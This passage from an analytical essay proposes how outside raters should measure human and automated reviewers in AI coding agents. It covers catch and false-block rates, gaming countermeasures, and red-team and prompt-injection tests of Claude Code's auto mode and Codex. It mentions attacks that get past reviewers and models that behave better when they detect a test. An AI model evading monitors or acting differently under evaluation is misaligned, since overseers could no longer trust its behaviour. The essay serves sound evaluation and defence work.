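| A model that reads the conversation and the command | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, also shown the command's effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The third reviewer did far better than auto mode on the harmful commands, but it also blocked most of their harmless twins. Wu and colleagues ran auto mode with another company's model as the agent and a third company's model as the classifier, so the result reflects Anthropic's design more than its product. They also wrote the tasks around the kind of hidden harm that Caper is built to detect. The gap between Caper and auto mode was smaller on a broader benchmark by other researchers, where harm occurred in 6.7% of tasks under Caper and 14.8% under auto mode.

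Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which the reviewer must tell problem cases from normal ones. A simple measure of this ability is the catch rate minus the false-block rate. It is zero for a reviewer that refuses at random, however often it refuses. In the twin test, the model TS-Guard blocked the harmful command in 8.8% of the dangerous tasks and the matching command in 8.8% of the twins, so its refusals carried no information about which tools were dangerous.

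Subtracting the false-block rate from the catch rate gives the two equal weight, which is wrong when dangerous actions are rare. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a false-block rate of 1% produces about ten mistaken blocks for every dangerous action. A better method would set a ceiling on false blocks, such as 1% of ordinary actions, and compare the catch rates of products that stay below it.

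A product's catch rate and false-block rate must come from the same settings. Otherwise, a developer could advertise the catch rate of a strict mode next to the false-block rate of a lenient one. *Parallax* (2026) reports that its proposed security system for agents blocked none of 50 legitimate actions in its default configuration and 18 of 50 in its strictest. Small samples can also make products look better than they are. A reviewer that blocks none of 50 harmless actions could still have an underlying false-block rate of almost 6%. The UK AI Security Institute's *CodeIPI*, an open test of prompt injection, has only ten harmless tasks, and blocking none of them is compatible with an underlying rate of 26%.

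### After a refusal

After each refusal, the rater checks the outcome. An agent that gave up would pass this check, so the rater should also record how often the agent finishes the job safely. In the twin test, the agent safely finished 60.8% of the dangerous tasks with Caper, which gives the agent a reason for each block, and 7.8% with auto mode.

Some reviewers act only after the agent has started, so their delay matters too. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident, disclosed by OpenAI, in which the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but stopping the run took another two and a half hours. If data leaves the company before anyone stops the agent, the rater should count that as a miss.

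### Use, incidents and liability

To weight each mode's results by use, the rater needs to know how much people use each mode. The developer has these figures and an incentive to choose flattering ones. For example, it could count sessions even if most of the risky actions happen in a few long ones. The rater should specify the measure in advance, preferably the number of actions in each mode, and compare the developer's figures with the settings used by a panel of volunteers.

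Incident data are most useful as a check on the tests. If a product that stops 76% of dangerous actions in tests causes as much serious harm per session as one that stops 8%, either the tests are missing something or the first product's model attempts more dangerous actions. Raw incident counts would be misleading, because popular products have more incidents and candid developers report more of them. Rates require a lot of data, because a product with no serious incidents in 10,000 sessions could still have a true rate of three in 10,000.

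The rater should also report how much liability the vendor accepts, by working out what a customer would recover in a few standard cases. For example, if an American on a $20 monthly plan lost $2,000 of data, Anthropic's terms would allow a claim of at most $120, or 6% of the loss. Meta's cap for Muse is higher, at $250, but its terms exclude losses from mistaken or unauthorised actions, so the customer might get nothing. Comparing only the caps would therefore rank the two companies in the wrong order.

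Accepting liability is hard to fake because it costs more if the product is worse. Suppose a developer promises to cover losses of up to $1,000. If one user in 1,000 loses that much each year, the promise costs $1 per user per year, and if one in 50 does, it costs $20. An approval prompt costs about the same in either case. The promise also gives the developer a financial reason to prevent harm, which in the multitask model means a higher reward for protection.

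However, a rich company can afford to cover the losses from a bad product, while a startup with a good one might not survive a single large claim. The rater should therefore publish liability next to the protection score without combining them.

### How developers could game each measure

Every one of these measures can become a target:

| Measure | How a developer could game it | Countermeasure |
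|---|---|---|
| Shipped settings | Ship strict defaults for the test and loosen them in an update | Retest without warning |
| Coverage | Add review only to the routes that the rater is known to test | Test every route, including newly added tools |
| People's catch rate | Supply alert testers or hint at the purpose of the study | Let the rater recruit the testers and write the instructions |
| Automated reviewer's catch rate | Tune the reviewer to known test items | Keep the items secret and replace them each round |
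| Refusals that hold | Make the agent abandon the task after any refusal | Count how often it finishes safely |
| False-block rate | Use a lenient mode for the harmless requests | Mix harmless and dangerous requests in the same sessions |
| Use-weighted score | Choose a flattering way to count use | Fix the measure in advance and survey users independently |
| Incidents | Define incidents narrowly or discourage reports | Use one definition for all products and search public reports |
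| Liability | Offer a high cap with broad exclusions | Apply the terms to standard cases |

Developers may be able to see secret test items the first time a rater uses them, because most agents rely on models that run on the developer's servers. Old items can still help detect tuning. Suppose a product refuses 95 of 100 old dangerous requests but only 75 of 100 new ones. That gap is about twice its margin of error, so either the developer tuned the product to the old set or the new requests are harder. The rater can find out which by running both sets on a reviewer whose version hasn't changed since before the old set came into use.

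A product might also behave better when it detects a test, as Volkswagen's cars did. This can happen without the developer intending it, because AI models can change their behaviour when a situation looks like a test. The best defence is to build the tests from real work and compare the results with ordinary use. If a reviewer refuses 5% of ordinary requests during the test but 1% of similar requests in customers' logs, it is probably stricter when tested. Developers may already have much of this data. OpenAI, for example, monitors how often the reviewer in Codex rejects requests, how much delay it adds and how often users override it.

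*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes checking human reviewers in a similar way, by comparing how often they overrule a machine with how often the machine is wrong. Suppose an audit finds that 2% of an agent's requests are harmful, and a reviewer has approved its last 1,000 requests. A reviewer who catches 15% of harmful requests would have only a 5% chance of approving that many in a row ((1 − 0.02 × 0.15)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so this reviewer probably catches less than 15%.

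### Two outside tests of Claude Code's reviewer

Two outside groups have tested Claude Code's automated reviewer with attacks that Anthropic hadn't seen. Both tests used some of these countermeasures but left gaps.

In a two-week pilot, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. The attacks covered broad failures, data leaks and safety-related threats. Apollo shared the attacks that got through with Anthropic, which strengthened the reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it protects. Apollo then tested the new version on a held-out set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to. The new version caught about half of the attacks in this set that the old one had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Across the shared and held-out sets together, Anthropic reports that the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

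The result on the held-out set is the better evidence, because Anthropic couldn't tune the reviewer to it. The 7% includes the shared attacks, and Anthropic doesn't give a separate miss rate for the others. It also doesn't say how many attacks there were, so outsiders can't calculate the sampling error. It doesn't give a false-block rate either, so the improvement could partly come from a reviewer that blocks more of everything. Anthropic warns that the attacks were more malicious than anything its model would do unprompted, so the 7% shouldn't be read as the miss rate in normal use.

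Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes the pilot's methods and lessons but gives no numerical results, so all the figures come from Anthropic. Neither company states in its account who paid for the pilot. Apollo sells an agent-monitoring tool and hopes to run more of these tests for AI developers, so it has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with them.

Anthropic did pay for the second test, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each against every model. The number of successful attacks follows from the percentages that Anthropic published:

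| Product and mode | Successful attacks | Attempts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with auto mode, three models | 0 | 2,160 | 0% |
| Claude Code in bypass mode, three models | 2 | 2,160 | 0.09% |
| Codex with automated review | 42 | 720 | 5.83% |
| Codex with full access | 137 | 720 | 19.03% |

The test reveals almost nothing about Claude Code's reviewer, because only two attacks succeeded without it. In Codex, the stricter mode cut the number of successful attacks by 69%, but the sandbox may explain part of that drop, because full access removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer. To measure a reviewer separately, the rater has to give it dangerous actions directly, as Apollo did, instead of waiting for a well-behaved model to attempt them.

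The 720 attempts per model also provide less evidence than 720 different scenarios would, because they repeat the same 72. If no attack succeeds in any of the 72 scenarios, attacks could still succeed in up to 4% of similar ones. Trajectory Labs had optimised the attacks against an older Claude model, whereas a real attacker could keep adjusting them to the current one. Later in August, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on auto mode that he says works 80% of the time, according to Willison's *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (2026).

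Results also depend on where the agent works and how many attempts the attacker gets. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios, but that the success rate was 2.0% after 15 attempts in a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. For the previous model, Opus 4.8, VentureBeat found that Anthropic's published attack success rates differed about tenfold between settings such as coding and browsing. A rater should choose the settings and the number of attempts before seeing any results, and use the same ones for every product.

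### Adding, multiplying and minimum scores

The way a rater combines the measures can decide which product wins. Here are two invented products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety features on a checklist | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Coverage | 60% | 95% |
| Catch rate | 14% | 80% |
| Protection, if every refusal holds | 8% | 76% |

A wins on features, but B stops nine times as many dangerous actions.

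Suppose the rater adds up points for features, coverage and the catch rate. With equal weights, A gets 58 out of 100 and B gets 78. But if features make up 70% of the score and the other two measures 15% each, A wins 81 to 68. A wins whenever features count for more than about 56%. The rater may have no good reason for choosing one set of weights over another, and developers would lobby for the weights that suit them.

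Adding scores also lets a strength in one area offset a failure in another. A product that sends every dangerous action to a reviewer who approves them all would get half the available points for coverage and catch rate, even though it prevents none of them. It would correctly get zero if the two scores were multiplied.

Multiplication also gives developers more reason to fix the weakest part. If A raised its coverage by ten points, to 70%, its protection would rise by only 1.4 points. Raising its catch rate by ten points would add 6. Under a sum with equal weights, both improvements would raise the score by the same amount.

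Sandboxing and liability shouldn't be multiplied into the score. A sandbox and a reviewer can each stop an action that the other would let through, so a missing sandbox shouldn't reduce the score to zero. The extended formula instead applies the reviewer only to what the sandbox lets through. Liability doesn't belong there because a vendor's terms don't change how many actions its reviewer stops.

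Multiplying the measures compounds their errors, but usually only slightly. If a rater tests each measure on 100 cases and finds 95% coverage, an 80% catch rate and 95% of refusals holding, protection is 72% with a margin of error of about 8 points, roughly the same as for the catch rate alone. It is a bigger problem if the rater measures coverage on one set of dangerous actions and the catch rate on another, because the actions that reach the reviewer may be unusually easy to recognise. It is safer to follow a single set of actions to the end, use the share stopped as the score, and keep the separate measures to show what went wrong.

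A third option is to require a minimum on each measure, such as 90% coverage and a 70% catch rate. This is easy to explain and rules out products with one disastrous weakness. But a developer that passes has no reason to improve further, and many close results depend on luck. With 100 planted requests, a product with a true catch rate of 75% would fail the 70% minimum about one time in ten, and a product with a true rate of 65% would pass about one time in six.

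The best combination is probably to use minimums to decide which products qualify, then rank those by the share of dangerous actions they stop. Products whose scores differ by less than the margin of error should share a rank.

### Cost and deception

Testing people is the expensive part. At $50 an hour, 200 testers working for 90 minutes each would cost $15,000 per product, or $450,000 for the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index, excluding staff time. Automated reviewers cost far less to run. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' test of Caper, model fees were about two cents per task, so most of the money would go towards writing new test items and checking the results.

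*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) identifies further difficulties with such studies. They need people with expertise in psychology, their results may not apply in other settings, and it isn't clear how often to repeat them. A product update or a change of staff could make an old result obsolete. Apollo Research expects to repeat its tests when a developer ships a new reviewer or when the underlying models become riskier.

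A rater could save money by testing human reviewers less often than automated ones, perhaps once a year instead of after every major update. Many coding agents show similar prompts, a command with buttons to allow or refuse it, so one study of that design could provide a rough estimate for several products. The estimate would not account for differences in how often each product interrupts people, which may matter as much as what the prompt displays.

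Seeded tests also require some deception. A tester in Anthropic's experiment who approved the planted command and then noticed the mistake could have spent the next hour wrongly believing they had wiped a database. Few people would object to this if they had agreed to a study with an undisclosed purpose, learned the truth right afterwards, and could withdraw their data. The rater should also pay everyone the same and never give individual results to an employer.

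Planting requests in people's real jobs is harder to justify. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting errors, which they call canaries, to test directly whether oversight is working. They suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or be retrained. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data to judge performance. Reviewers who fear for their jobs might refuse anything unfamiliar, which would raise both the catch rate and the false-block rate.

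An employer could reduce the deception by telling staff that planted requests sometimes appear, without saying when. This would spoil a public ranking by making the testers more alert than ordinary users, but an employer wants staff to be more alert. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends seeded faults partly as practice, so that reviewers keep checking. Developers could also build occasional planted requests into their products, which would give users a reason to read prompts that are otherwise almost always harmless. But users would face even more prompts, and some might dismiss real dangers as drills.

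### Access for outside evaluators

A rater can do much of this testing with an ordinary account and without the developer's knowledge. Changing the text of an approval prompt may require control over the product's interface, but the rater can instead lead the agent to propose something that only looks dangerous, such as deleting a folder of invented customer records. However, only the developer has figures on use, incidents and refusals in customers' sessions, and the rater may also need the developer's permission for deliberate attacks.

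When evaluators rely on the developer, the developer gains some control over the results. Pistillo and colleagues cite an assessment by the evaluation group METR of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which they call the most extensive independent assessment so far. Most of the decisive evidence is missing from the public version, and a planned check of how much computing power went to safety was dropped partway through. They conclude that voluntary arrangements are unlikely to be enough in the long run. Apollo carries out such assessments and would benefit from rules that require them, but the example is still a good reason to agree on the scope and the right to publish before testing starts.

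Some developers will refuse to cooperate. If the rater leaves the results blank for those who refuse, developers with poor products have a strong reason to do so. The rater could instead enter the worst result among comparable products, label it as an assumption, and replace it when the developer provides evidence. This would be hard on small companies that lack the staff to respond to raters, so the request for data should be short.

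Who pays for the testing also matters. Insurers fund the crash tests that have worked well for cars, and insurers or large buyers could fund tests of agents. Developers could also pay into a common fund, as long as the rater, not the developer, chooses who tests each product.

### A checklist as an entry requirement

A feature checklist is still useful in this scheme because it takes little work to apply and some features are worth requiring even though they don't raise the catch rate. Users need a way to stop the agent and to revoke standing grants, and investigators need logs that show whether a person or a rule approved each action. Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with experiments, for example by running an experiment when the checklist doesn't give a clear answer. For a ranking, running the experiment on every product that passes the checklist makes more sense, because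 an approval prompt can meet a clear requirement and still stop very little.

The checklist should be pass or fail, with no credit for extra features. Product A would then gain nothing from the four features that B lacks, and its developer would have no reason to add an eleventh. The items should also describe what a product must achieve and leave the method open. A requirement for approval prompts would exclude an agent that instead makes every deletion reversible, while a requirement to prevent or undo serious damage would let it compete.

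An arrangement can satisfy an item such as "a person approves risky actions" even if the reviewer can't exercise independent judgement. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight". Claims about reviewers should therefore be tested in the experiment.

The list should also be short. If it required all ten features in the example, it would exclude B, and the only product left to recommend would stop 8% of dangerous actions.
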